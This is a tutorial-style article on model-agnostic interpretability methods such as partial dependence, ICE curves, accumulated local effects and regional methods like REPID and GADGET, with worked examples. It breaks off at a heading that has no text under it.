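# Model-agnostic explainers and the grammar of model exploration

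## What does it mean to explain a model without looking inside it?

A predictive model is a function that takes a row of values and returns a number, such as a price or a probability. In tabular data, each row is one case, or instance, and each column is one input variable, or feature. In *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024) use a table of 270 patients and 13 features, including age, resting blood pressure and type of chest pain. They train a model f to estimate the probability that a patient has heart disease. For one 56-year-old patient, f returns 66%. A doctor who has to act on that number will want to know why the model returned it.

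The model in this case is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree sorts instances into groups using yes-or-no questions about single features, such as whether the cholesterol level is below some threshold, and gives every instance in a group the same prediction. The learning algorithm picks each question so that the predictions in the two new groups are as close as possible to the true outcomes. One tree is easy to read, but its predictions are often poor, and a slightly different training set can produce a very different tree. A random forest reduces this instability by growing each tree on a random resample of the training rows, considering only a few randomly chosen features at each split, and averaging the trees' predictions or taking a majority vote.

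The parameters of a forest are the features and thresholds at all of these splits, plus the values at the ends of the branches. Anyone can print them, but each means very little on its own. A threshold deep in a tree applies only to the instances that passed all the earlier splits, and that tree is one among hundreds. In a linear model, by contrast, a single parameter can be easy to interpret. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, predict the mathematics grades of students in Portugal as 10.46 plus 0.77 times the student's grade in Portuguese, measured from the average. The 0.77 is the strength of the association between the two grades. Their three-layer neural network, which uses all the available features, reduces the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but a large weight in the network may raise the prediction, lower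 it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

Breiman (2001), the inventor of random forests, expressed this trade-off as school grades in the essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. Single trees get an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, while forests get an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. On a data set of letters, a single tree misclassified 12.4% of the test cases and a forest 3.4%. Breiman advised readers to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works.

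### Treating the model as a black box

Model-agnostic methods follow this advice without looking inside the model. According to *DALEX* (Biecek, 2018), they assume only that the model's prediction function can be called at any chosen data point. A doctor could take the 56-year-old patient, change the blood pressure from 130 to 160, keep everything else the same and read off the new prediction, without knowing whether f is a forest, a neural network or a formula on paper. These methods typically need more computing time than methods built for one type of model (*midr*, 2025).

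*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes the main case for working this way. Developers can use whatever model predicts best and replace it later without teaching its users to read a new kind of explanation. Probably the strongest point is that developers can also compare two models of different kinds, because their predictions share a common scale, while a regression coefficient and a tree's threshold do not.

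Ribeiro and colleagues also concede some drawbacks. A flexible model may use the same feature differently for different instances, so explanations of single predictions can be inconsistent. Where law or ethics requires an exact account of a decision, a black box may be unacceptable even with a good explanation. If a simple model is just as accurate, it may well be the better choice.

### What people want to know about a model

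Most questions about a model fall under four headings:

- How good are its predictions?
- Which features matter to it?
- How does the prediction respond when a feature changes?
- Why did it make this particular prediction?

An explainer is a technique for answering one such question. For the heart-disease forest, Wright and colleagues answer the last three. Shuffling patients' values for the number of major blood vessels visible under X-ray raised the classification error by around 87%, more than shuffling any other feature did. For most patients, the predicted risk grows once blood pressure passes 130. For the patient whose prediction was 66%, the number of vessels contributed most, while age and blood pressure contributed little.

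These answers come at two levels. An instance-level explainer concerns one prediction, and a data-set-level explainer summarises the model's behaviour over many instances. Biecek and Burzykowski (2021) organise their textbook, *Explanatory Model Analysis*, around this division. Their chapter *Introduction to Dataset-level Exploration* gives typical uses of the second level, such as finding medical measurements that could be left out of a model, or patients for whom its survival predictions are extremely wrong. The chapter adds that such summaries apply to a population only if the data are a representative sample of it.

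The same question can have different answers for a single prediction and for the model as a whole. In the heart-disease forest, as blood pressure increases from 100, predicted risk falls for some patients and rises for others, a difference that a single average curve hides.

### Additivity and interaction

How much information an average loses depends on whether the model is additive. In an additive model, the prediction is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature. For example, if g(x1, x2) = x1 + 2x2, raising x2 by 1 adds 2 to the prediction whatever x1 is, so one curve per feature describes the whole model.

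The model f(x1, x2) = (x1 + 1)x2 has no single "effect of x2" to report. Raising x2 from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the prediction when x1 = 0, 2 when x1 = 1, and nothing when x1 = −1. The model expands to x2 + x1x2, and the product x1x2 is an interaction, meaning the part of the joint effect of several features that is not the sum of their separate effects. This model is a good test case because one can work out every explainer on it by hand and compare the answers.

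Interactions can also be negative. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) uses the logical expression "1 OR 1" as an example. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected result is 3/4. Learning that either input is 1 raises the expectation to 1, a gain of 1/4. Learning both also gains only 1/4, rather than the 1/2 the separate gains add up to, so the interaction is −1/4. A method that changes only one input at a time can therefore fail badly. Starting from the complete expression, hiding either input alone changes nothing, so the method would conclude that neither input matters.

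An average curve can fail in a similar way. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulated 1,000 instances in which the outcome falls by 5 for each unit of x2 when a third feature is negative, and rises by 5 otherwise. They trained a model on these data and plotted its average response to x2. The curve was almost flat, as if x2 were irrelevant, because the two slopes cancelled. The curves for individual instances clearly rose or fell.

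### Correlated features and two ways of averaging

Correlation between features causes a different problem from interaction, because it is a property of the data rather than the model. Suppose that in the data for f(x1, x2) = (x1 + 1)x2, the feature x1 is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1 and x2 always equals x1, so their correlation is 1. An instance with both features equal to t gets the prediction t² + t, which lies between −0.25 and 2. But anyone can still query f at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1 and get −2, far below every prediction for an instance that can occur.

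An explainer may query a model at combinations of feature values that are unlikely to occur. This is harmless with a formula, but a trained model's prediction there is an extrapolation, and there may be no reason to trust it. In a medical example from Wright and colleagues, age and the maximum heart rate in a stress test are negatively correlated, and some explainers query the model about 70-year-olds with heart rates that people of that age are unlikely to reach.

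The problem arises because many explainers need the model's typical prediction when only some of the features have known values. They have to average over the rest, commonly in one of two ways. Marginal averaging lets the other features vary over all their values in the data, as if independent of the known ones. Conditional averaging uses only values that occur together with the known ones. For f at x1 = 0.5, the marginal average runs over every x2 from −1 to 1 and gives 1.5 × 0 = 0. The conditional average uses only x2 = 0.5 and gives 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the features were independent, the two averages would be equal.

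Friedman (2001) described both averages in *Greedy Function Approximation* and preferred the marginal one because the conditional one mixes the model's use of a feature with associations in the data. For example, the model h(x1, x2) = x2 ignores x1, but on the same data its conditional average is 0.5 at x1 = 0.5 and −0.5 at x1 = −0.5, as though x1 mattered. Its marginal average is 0 everywhere. The standard reply, repeated in *shapr* (2025), is that marginal averaging relies on implausible combinations of features, where the model's output has little practical relevance.

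In credit scoring, where age, length of employment and account balance tend to go together, marginal and conditional averaging can lead to contradictory explanations, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). It recommends marginal averaging as the default, with a discussion of the conditional version where the correlation is structural and meaningful. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither is preferable in general. They tried both on credit risk and on a problem in biology, and a different one did better in each. This seems right, since marginal averaging describes what f does with its inputs, while conditional averaging describes what f predicts for the kinds of cases that actually occur.

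### From the model to the world

Everything so far concerns f, and an explainer can describe f accurately even when f is misleading about the world. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) recounts the case of an algorithm that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent such patients straight to intensive care. A correct explanation of the model would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, and a hospital that took this as a reason to send asthmatics home would put them in danger.

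Freiesleben and colleagues therefore separate two goals that people often confuse. An auditor checks a model against known facts or norms to find oddities like the one about asthma, and may even be interested in how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. A scientist wants to learn about the phenomenon behind the data, which requires further assumptions.

Suppose we want to know what mathematics grade to expect from students with a given grade in Portuguese. Averaging a model's predictions over such students, which is called conditional averaging, estimates the answer if the model is close to the best possible predictor. Freiesleben and colleagues can put a confidence interval around the estimate, but only by assuming that the learning algorithm finds the best predictor on average over training sets, which nobody can test. Even then, the result is only an association and doesn't show that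 getting better at Portuguese improves a student's mathematics.

Zhao and Hastie noticed that Friedman's marginal average has the same formula as a standard adjustment in causal inference. The average can be interpreted causally when the averaged-over features include no effects of the feature under study and account for every common cause that links it to the outcome. Only knowledge of the subject can establish that these conditions hold. In data on 506 areas of Boston, Zhao and Hastie found that predicted house prices barely responded to air pollution until it reached a fairly high level, and then dropped. They assumed that pollution was not a cause of any other feature, but still left open whether the drop was causal.

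An explanation also depends on which model is being explained. Breiman once trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Each gave a different picture of the data, so accurate explanations of the 32 would also differ, and we could not use predictive accuracy to choose between them.

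### How the methods developed

Two of the basic tools date from 2001 and came out of work on ensembles of trees. Friedman introduced partial dependence, which plots the marginal average as a curve, to interpret boosted trees, and noted that it would work for any black-box method. Breiman, in *Random Forests*, measured a feature's importance by shuffling its values and recording how much the error grew; other researchers later extended this to models of any kind. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko divided a single prediction among features using the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players. Goldstein and colleagues then split partial dependence into one curve per instance, called individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, in work published in a journal in 2015.

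LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, followed in 2016. It queries the model at many points around one instance and fits a simple model to the results, giving nearby points more weight. By then there were enough ways to explain a prediction that people had trouble telling how they were related. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that six of them share one additive form and proposed SHAP values, a version of Shapley values, as a common standard. Collections of explainers came next, including Biecek's 2018 DALEX package, which applies many of these methods to any model through one interface.

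## How does the prediction respond when one feature is changed?

The most direct way to see how a model uses a feature is to take one instance, change that feature and keep everything else the same. Doing this over a whole range of values gives a ceteris-paribus profile, named after the Latin for "other things held constant". For an instance x* and a feature j, the height of the profile at the value z is

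h(z) = f(x* with feature j set to z).

The ICE curves of Goldstein and colleagues are the same curves under another name. Drawing one takes three steps:

1. Choose a grid of values for the feature.
2. Make one copy of the instance for each value on the grid, and overwrite the feature with that value.
3. Query the model on every copy, and plot the predictions against the grid.

*Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, a draft chapter of Biecek and Burzykowski's textbook, illustrates changing one feature at a time with Henry, a 47-year-old man travelling in first class on the Titanic. A random forest gives him a 24.6% chance of survival. Changing his class to second lowers the prediction to 5.4%, and changing it to deck crew raises it to 45.4%. The prediction would also rise substantially if he were younger than about 13. By default, the DALEX software uses 101 evenly spaced values for a numerical feature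 and every category for a categorical one.

### From one instance to the average

Henry's profile may look nothing like another passenger's. A partial-dependence profile summarises many instances by averaging their ceteris-paribus profiles:

PD(z) = E[f(X with feature j set to z)].

The expectation is a marginal average over all the other features. In practice nobody knows their joint distribution, and the n instances in a data set stand in for it:

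PD(z) ≈ (1/n) × the sum of f(xᵢ with feature j set to z) over all instances i.

Evaluating a grid of m values for n instances takes m × n queries per feature. With 101 values and 100 instances, that is 10,100 queries, or 131,300 for a model with 13 features. DALEX samples 100 instances by default to limit the number of queries, so two runs can give slightly different curves.

*Partial-dependence Profiles*, another chapter of the textbook, reports that most Titanic passengers' profiles for age drop considerably between the ages of 2 and 18, as does their average. In a tutorial by ModelOriented, the group that publishes DALEX, the average predicted chance of survival for a similar forest is 54% at two months, 59% at age 4 and 54% again at age 7.

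How well the average represents the individual curves depends on the model. In an additive model, all the profiles for a feature are parallel, so their average has the same shape. Zhao and Hastie point out a second favourable case, in which the model is a product of one function of the feature and another function of everything else. The partial-dependence profile then recovers the first function up to a constant factor, though that factor can be zero.

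### A flat average of sloping lines

The model f(x1, x2) = (x1 + 1)x2 is a product of this kind. As before, x1 is uniform between −1 and 1, and x2 always equals x1. For an instance with x2 = b, the profile for x1 is (z + 1)b, a straight line with slope b. For an instance with x1 = a, the profile for x2 is (a + 1)z, a line with slope a + 1. Five evenly spaced instances are enough to see what averaging does:

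| Instance (x1, x2) | Profile for x1 | Profile for x2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (−1, −1) | −(z + 1) | 0 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.5(z + 1) | 0.5z |
| (0, 0) | 0 | z |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5(z + 1) | 1.5z |
| (1, 1) | z + 1 | 2z |
| Average | 0 | z |

The full distribution gives the same averages. The mean of x2 is 0, so the profile for x1 is (z + 1) × 0 = 0 everywhere. The mean of x1 + 1 is 1, so the profile for x2 is z.

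Changing x1 changes every prediction except where x2 is 0, although anyone who saw only the flat line would conclude that x1 has no effect. Moving x1 from −1 to 1 raises the prediction by 2 for the instance with x2 = 1 and lowers it by 2 for the instance with x2 = −1. The profile for x2 is less misleading because no instance has a falling curve, but its slope of 1 is correct only for the instance with x1 = 0. The individual slopes range from 0 to 2.

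### Looking at the individual curves

The simplest remedy is to draw the individual curves together with their average. Goldstein and colleagues did this for 156 patients in a clinical trial who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine for depression. The partial-dependence profile for treatment was flat, in line with an earlier analysis that found no significant difference between the two. But the individual curves crossed, and switching from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by between −3 and +3 points on a standard depression scale, depending on the patient, which is almost 20% of the observed range and clinically significant. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried ones with the drug. These predictions are rough, as the model explained only about 40% of the variation even in its training data.

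Curves at very different heights are hard to compare by eye. Goldstein and colleagues therefore centre them by subtracting each curve's value at one chosen point, usually the lowest or highest value of the feature, so that all the curves meet there. In the Boston housing data, the centred curves for the age of homes fan out, with some rising and others falling. Colouring them by the number of rooms gives a likely reason: predicted prices tend to rise with age in areas with larger homes and fall in areas with smaller ones. Plotting the slope of each curve also helps reveal interactions, because without them all the slope curves coincide. Here the slopes were all close to zero up to an age of about 60 and then separated.

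A trained model also picks up noise, so its curves may differ even when the features do not interact in the process that generated the data. Goldstein and colleagues suggest a visual test. They generate 19 artificial data sets in which the feature has a purely additive effect, train the same kind of model on each, and hide the real plot among the 19 resulting plots. A viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking out the real plot by luck. The depression plot was easy to find. A plot of predicted wine quality against acidity was much harder to pick out, so the evidence for an interaction there is modest.

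### Clusters and groups

Individual curves are hard to follow when a plot has hundreds of them, so a compromise is to average within groups of similar curves. *Partial-dependence Profiles* groups the age curves of 100 Titanic passengers by the distance between them and finds three clusters. Predicted survival drops sharply before age 18 in the first, declines almost linearly with age in the second, and hardly changes in the third. For f, two clusters of profiles for x1 would give average lines of 0.5(z + 1) and −0.5(z + 1), which is much better than a flat line.

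Clustering does not identify the passengers in each cluster or explain why they belong together. If we suspect that a particular feature is responsible, we can group by that feature instead. In age profiles split by sex, predicted survival is fairly stable across ages for women but depends much more on age for men. The forest has therefore learned an interaction between age and sex, which the average profile for all passengers does not show.

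Sometimes the same checks show that one average is enough. In the textbook's simulated data on apartment prices, the predicted price is highest for very old and very new buildings. The profiles for construction year have this U shape in all three clusters and are roughly parallel across the city's districts.

### Searching for the groups automatically

Someone has to think of grouping the curves by sex, whereas regional methods search for suitable groups automatically and describe each one with a simple rule such as "female and in first class". VINE, an early regional method, clusters the curves and then looks for a rule that describes each cluster. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) found in *REPID* that VINE's rules can overlap and that some clusters still mix curves of different shapes.

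Their own method, REPID, chooses the groups and the rules together, using a decision tree:

1. Subtract its own mean from each ceteris-paribus profile, so that only the shape remains.
2. For every other feature and every possible threshold, split the instances into two groups.
3. In each group, add up the squared distances between the curves and their average over all grid points.
4. Keep the split with the smallest total, and repeat the search within each group.

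Herbinger and colleagues prove that this total depends only on interactions with the feature under study. The feature's additive effect shifts all the centred curves equally, so it cancels out.

For f, the centred profiles for x1 are the lines bz, where b is the instance's value of x2. How much they differ depends on the variance of b, which is 1/3 over the whole data set. Splitting at x2 = 0 leaves two groups with a variance of 1/12 each, which removes 75% of the variation. The two regional profiles are lines with slopes 0.5 and −0.5. Splitting each group in half again raises the variation removed to 93.75%. No finite number of splits removes all of it, because the slope changes continuously with x2.

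Trees do better when an interaction switches on at a threshold. In one simulation by Herbinger and colleagues, the slope for a feature was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on two other features. Their tree-based method, REPID, identified those two features and removed 97.5% of the variation with three splits.

The results on real data are less tidy. In a random forest predicting survival on the Titanic, splitting the curves for age into groups removed 64% of the variation between them. Splits on sex accounted for 28 percentage points, passenger class for 17, fare for 13 and port of embarkation for 6. Sex therefore interacts most with age, but grouping by sex alone misses much of the variation. Women in the upper or middle class, or with expensive tickets, had a high predicted chance of survival at any age. For women in the lower class with cheap tickets, the predicted chance fell with age. For men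 in the middle and lower classes, it dropped sharply between birth and the age of 20 to 30.

These percentages also measure interaction strength. An older measure, the H-statistic, compares the joint partial-dependence profile of two features with the sum of their separate profiles. For f, subtracting the separate profiles 0 and x2 leaves the interaction, x1x2. The H-statistic divides the size of this remainder by the total variation of the joint profile, which includes the features' separate effects, so Herbinger and colleagues could raise its value by shrinking one feature's separate effect without changing the interaction.

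### Regions for several features at once

REPID finds different regions for each feature, so someone studying both age and fare must keep track of two ways of dividing the passengers. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with GADGET, a method that adds up the variation for several features before choosing each split. GADGET includes REPID as the special case of one feature, and it also works with other kinds of effect curve.

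One application of GADGET concerns COMPAS, a commercial system that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. A model was trained to reproduce the system's high and low ratings for 3,373 defendants from their age, number of prior crimes, severity of the charge, ethnicity and gender. GADGET split the defendants first by age and then by prior crimes, and the four resulting regions removed 86% of the variation. Predicted risk fell quickly with age and stayed low after 32 among defendants with few prior crimes, but fell only slowly among those with more than four.

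On average, predicted risk was slightly higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants. The regional results showed that differences by ethnicity and gender were especially large among people over 32 with many prior crimes and people under 32 with few. A single average would have understated a possible bias against these two groups. These results come from the imitation model, and COMPAS itself may behave differently.

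In a model of hourly bike rentals, a single split between working days and other days removed 88% of the variation in the two features studied, hour and working day. On working days rentals peak at rush hour and dip around noon, and the pattern reverses on days off. Herbinger and colleagues used accumulated-local curves for this model, which are better suited to correlated features.

Simulations suggest that the choice of curve affects whether GADGET splits on the right feature. When neural networks were trained on data in which two interacting features had a correlation of 0.9, GADGET made its first split on the wrong feature in 30% of runs with partial-dependence curves, but always chose the right one with accumulated-local curves. At correlations up to 0.7, it chose the right feature every time with both kinds of curve.

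*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further by searching for regions where two different explanations of the same model agree as closely as possible. Its example contains the term 3x1x2, where x2 is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The average effect of x1 is zero overall, but 3x1 in the region where x2 is 1 and −3x1 in the region where x2 is −1. Within each region, an explanation gives the same result whether it counts interactions fully or leaves them out.

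*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) builds a new model that is additive within each region. It finds the regions from the variation in a reference model's partial-dependence curves, and argues that genuine interactions increase this variation even when correlation distorts the curves. This is plausible, but in the GADGET simulations strong correlation sometimes led to a split on the wrong feature.

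### When the curve has a causal meaning

Zhao and Hastie's conditions for reading a partial-dependence profile causally come from the back-door adjustment formula of Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal inference. Let do(Xⱼ = z) mean that someone intervenes and sets feature j to z, and let C be the set of all the other features. The formula is

E[Y | do(Xⱼ = z)] = the average of E[Y | Xⱼ = z, C] over the marginal distribution of C.

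If the model's predictions are close to the true expected outcome given all the features, we can put f in place of the expectation on the right. The result is the partial-dependence profile. The formula is valid under the back-door criterion, which states the two conditions from the previous section precisely:

- None of the features in C is an effect of feature j.
- The features in C block every back-door path, which is a chain of causal links between feature j and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into feature j.

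Back-door paths typically come from common causes. If wealthy patients tend to get a newer treatment and also live longer for other reasons, wealth opens such a path, and averaging over wealth blocks it. Adding a feature to C can also open a path that was closed. If the feature is a shared effect of two separate causes, adjusting for it creates an association between them.

The first condition often fails. In the Boston data, house prices tend to be higher further from the city's employment centres. Zhao and Hastie treat this overall trend as the total effect of distance, since the other features are unlikely to affect location. Yet in the individual profiles of a random forest, predicted prices fall as distance grows, mostly very close to the centres. The two results are compatible because distance may raise prices indirectly, for example through lower crime, while buyers still pay more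 to live centrally when crime and everything else are equal. The profiles hold crime fixed, so they leave out the indirect effect.

*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) draws separate curves for a feature's total effect on the prediction and its direct effect. In one example, a model predicts graduates' starting salaries from their parents' income and their school's funding, and income affects funding. The total-effect curve shows the predicted salary when income changes and funding changes as a result. Drawing it requires a causal model of how income affects funding, which the salary model does not contain. The direct-effect curve keeps funding at its observed values and is identical to the partial-dependence profile.

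The same issue arises for f. Suppose the outcome really is (x1 + 1)x2. The data are the same whether x1 causes x2 or x2 causes x1. If x1 causes x2, setting x1 to z also sets x2 to z, and the outcome is z² + z. If x2 causes x1, setting x1 to z leaves x2 unchanged, and the average outcome is 0, as in the partial-dependence profile.

In a 2024 talk, *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*, Zhao says that one of these difficulties disappears if we only want to explain the model. The inputs fully determine a model's output, so no hidden common cause can distort the relationship between the inputs and the output. But the causal relationships among the inputs still matter.

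Zhao's example has two independent features, x1 and x2, each equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability. The model returns x2, so x1 appears to have no effect. Now suppose that x2 is the product of x1 and a hidden random sign. Flipping x1 then flips both x2 and the model's output. The features have the same joint distribution as before, and the partial-dependence profile for x1 is still flat.

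## What happens to these curves when features are correlated?

Keeping everything else fixed is a problem when features normally change together. Larger flats usually have more rooms, for example, but a ceteris-paribus profile for floor area gives a five-room flat every area on the grid, including 20 square metres. A partial-dependence profile averages the resulting predictions with those for other flats. *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles*, another chapter of Biecek and Burzykowski's textbook, uses this example to introduce two alternative curves that stay closer to the data.

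A five-room flat of that size is barely possible, but even sensible combinations of features can produce unreliable predictions if the training data contain nothing like them. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, considers this lack of data the more important issue. Training does not penalise a forest for absurd predictions where there are no data.

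### How extrapolation distorts partial dependence

In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) simulated 200 instances in which x1 and x2 were almost equal and the outcome was exactly x1 + x2², so the true effect of x1 was a straight line. Apley then fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves and drew its partial-dependence profile for x1, which was much too high at small values of x1. Computing the profile at x1 = 0.2 requires predictions for instances with x1 = 0.2 and a large x2. The training data contained no such instances, and the tree greatly overestimated the outcome for them.

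The problem persisted even when the models predicted better. In a second simulation, Apley added noise to the outcome and trained neural networks on 50 data sets. The networks explained about 97% of the variance in cross-validation, close to the maximum possible with that much noise, but many of their partial-dependence profiles were too inaccurate to be much use. Cross-validation tests a model on instances like those in the training data, so it cannot detect bad predictions elsewhere.

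### Averaging over similar instances

One way to avoid extrapolation is to average only over instances whose value of the feature is already close to the point considered. This gives the local-dependence profile, also known as a conditional profile or M-plot:

LD(z) = E[f(X with feature j set to z) | Xⱼ = z].

The only change from partial dependence is that the average is conditional instead of marginal. The simplest estimator uses a neighbourhood. To find the height of the curve at 30 square metres, we could take all homes between 28 and 32 square metres, set their area to 30 and average the predictions. The resulting curve jumps whenever an instance enters or leaves the neighbourhood. A smoother estimator uses every instance but gives nearby ones more weight:

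LD(z) ≈ the sum of wᵢ(z) × f(xᵢ with feature j set to z), divided by the sum of wᵢ(z).

The weight wᵢ(z) is usually the height at z of a bell curve centered on instance i's value for the feature. A wider bell curve gives a smoother profile. For a categorical feature, the weight can be 1 for instances in the category and 0 for all others.

Local dependence has a different flaw because it mixes the effects of correlated features, a problem statisticians call omitted-variable bias. This is why x1 earlier seemed to matter in the model h(x1, x2) = x2, which ignores x1. In Apley's simulation with the tree, the local-dependence profiles for x1 and x2 were nearly the same, although one true effect was a line and the other a parabola.

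In the running example, f(x1, x2) = (x1 + 1)x2 and x2 always equals x1. The profiles for x1 and x2 are identical because the instances with x1 = z are also the instances with x2 = z, so both profiles equal f(z, z) = z(z + 1). The two profiles would also match each other for any other model on these data.

### Averaging changes instead of predictions

Apley, joined by Jingyu Zhu in later versions of the paper, proposed a third curve, the accumulated-local profile, better known as accumulated local effects (ALE). It also uses only similar instances, but averages the changes in their predictions. To estimate the effect of floor area at 30 square metres, we take homes of about that size, predict the price of each at 31 and at 29 square metres, and subtract. Each home's number of rooms is the same in both predictions, so anything it contributes on its own cancels out.

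The exact definition has four steps:

1. Take the partial derivative of f with respect to feature j. This local effect is the slope of an instance's ceteris-paribus profile.
2. Average the local effect over the instances with Xⱼ = u.
3. Integrate this average from the lowest value of the feature, z₀, up to z.
4. Add a constant c to set the height of the curve.

In one formula:

AL(z) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xⱼ | Xⱼ = u] du + c, with u running from z₀ to z.

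An accumulated-local profile averages the model's derivatives before integrating them, so the integration does not simply undo the differentiation. For x1 + x2², the derivative with respect to x1 is 1 everywhere, so the accumulated-local profile is x1 plus a constant, however strongly the features are correlated. The local-dependence profile is x1 plus the average of x2² among instances with that value of x1, which comes to roughly x1 + x1² in the simulation.

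For the running example, the derivative with respect to x1 is x2. Instances with x1 = u also have x2 = u, so the average local effect at u is u, and integrating from −1 to z gives (z² − 1)/2. The derivative with respect to x2 is x1 + 1. Its average at u is u + 1, and the integral is (z + 1)²/2.

| Profile | For x1 | For x2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial-dependence | 0 | z |
| Local-dependence | z(z + 1) | z(z + 1) |
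| Accumulated-local | (z² − 1)/2 + c | (z + 1)²/2 + c |

The constant is set by convention, and Apley chooses it so that the curve averages zero over the data. The mean of z² is 1/3, so (z² − 1)/2 averages −1/3, and the constant for x1 must be +1/3. *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* gives −1/3, a sign error that would make the curve average −2/3. For x2 the correct constant is −2/3. Some software shifts the curve to the average prediction instead, which changes its height but not its shape.

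The accumulated-local profile for x1 falls by 0.5 between −1 and 0 and rises by 0.5 between 0 and 1. This matches the model's behaviour near the data, where raising x1 lowers the prediction if x2 is negative and raises it if x2 is positive. With c = 0, the accumulated-local profiles for x1 and x2 add up to z(z + 1), which is the local-dependence profile. When both features increase together, each contributes part of the change in the prediction. The accumulated-local profiles divide the change between the features, while each feature's local-dependence profile includes all of it.

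### Estimating the curve with intervals

The predictions of a forest move in steps, so their derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the steps. The usual estimator therefore replaces derivatives with differences across short intervals:

1. Divide the range of the feature into K intervals, usually with the same number of instances in each.
2. For each instance, query the model twice, with the feature set to the upper and then to the lower limit of the instance's interval, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
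3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Subtract the mean of the resulting curve over all instances.

The textbook chapter tries this on eight evenly spaced instances of the running example, from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), divided into four intervals. With intervals of width 0.5, the difference for x1 is 0.5 × x2 for each instance, and the first four steps give:

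| Interval for x1 | Average x2 | Average difference | Running sum | Exact (z² − 1)/2 at upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 to −0.5 | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.38 |
| −0.5 to 0 | −0.29 | −0.14 | −0.57 | −0.50 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.43 | −0.38 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The running sum averages −0.36, so step 5 adds 0.36 to the curve, which is close to the exact constant of 1/3. Eight instances are enough to recover the curve's shape.

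An accumulated-local profile needs two queries per instance, whatever the number of intervals. For 100 instances that is 200 queries, compared with 10,100 for a partial-dependence profile with 101 grid points. Apley timed both methods on a model that used census data on 30,162 Americans to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The accumulated-local profile took about 9 seconds, and a partial-dependence profile with 100 grid points took about 9 minutes. The two methods produced nearly identical curves.

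The same approach works for a pair of features, with rectangular cells in place of intervals. Subtracting the two single-feature profiles leaves only the interaction, which is easy to misread. In the census model, going from 35 to 80 working hours a week lowered the interaction term for 75-year-olds by 0.5 on the log-odds scale. Their predicted chance of a high income still increased, because the separate effect of hours was larger, and the total change was about +0.6. Correlated features also leave many cells empty, and Apley fills these with the value from the nearest nonempty cell.

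### Should correlation change the shape of the curve?

Grömping argues that accumulated-local profiles have a conceptual flaw of their own when features are both correlated and interacting. For the model 200 + x1 − 0.5x2 + 0.1x1x2, where x1 averages 10 and x2 averages 50, the partial-dependence profile for x2 is a line with slope 0.5, whatever the correlation. The accumulated-local profile changes with the correlation, even though the model stays the same. It matches that line if the features are independent. At a correlation of 0.9 it bends upwards, with a slope of 0.14 at x2 = 40 and 0.86 at x2 = 60, and at −0.9 it bends the other way.

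This happens because the accumulated-local profile for a single feature includes part of the interaction. In the running example, it includes all of the interaction that occurs in the data. The accumulated-local interaction of x1 and x2 is −(x1 − x2)²/2, which is zero whenever x1 = x2. Partial dependence keeps the whole product x1x2 separate from the single-feature profiles.

Apley discusses a similar case, the model x1x2 with two standard normal features whose correlation is ρ. Partial dependence for x1 is flat, and the accumulated-local profile is the parabola ρ(x1² − 1)/2. The paper prints twice this value. Apley thinks the parabola is arguably more revealing, since the local effect of x1 does change sign, but considers the debate largely academic because nobody should interpret single-feature curves alone when interactions are strong.

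That answer doesn't fully address the objection, because people often look at single-feature curves first to decide what to examine next. But Grömping's own simulations show why partial dependence is risky for a trained model. A random forest trained on data from the model above, with a correlation of −0.9, explained 95% of the variance in its training data. Over the whole range of both features, including the corners with no data, its mean squared error was 336, compared with 0.04 for a linear model of the correct form. The forest's partial-dependence profile for x2 was almost flat. Its accumulated-local profile had roughly the right slope in the middle of the range, but not at the ends.

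The choice therefore depends largely on whether we trust the model away from the data. If we do, partial dependence is easier to interpret. For a forest trained on strongly correlated features, the accumulated-local profile seems the safer default.

Another option, which Grömping suggests, is to group the instances by the correlated feature, draw a partial-dependence profile for each group, and show it only over the values that occur in that group. In data on 392 cars, engine displacement and horsepower had a correlation of 0.90. Predicted fuel economy fell most steeply with displacement among the least powerful cars and hardly changed among the most powerful. Like the regional methods of the previous section, this approach reveals an interaction. It also leaves out most of the extrapolation.

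### Comparing the three curves

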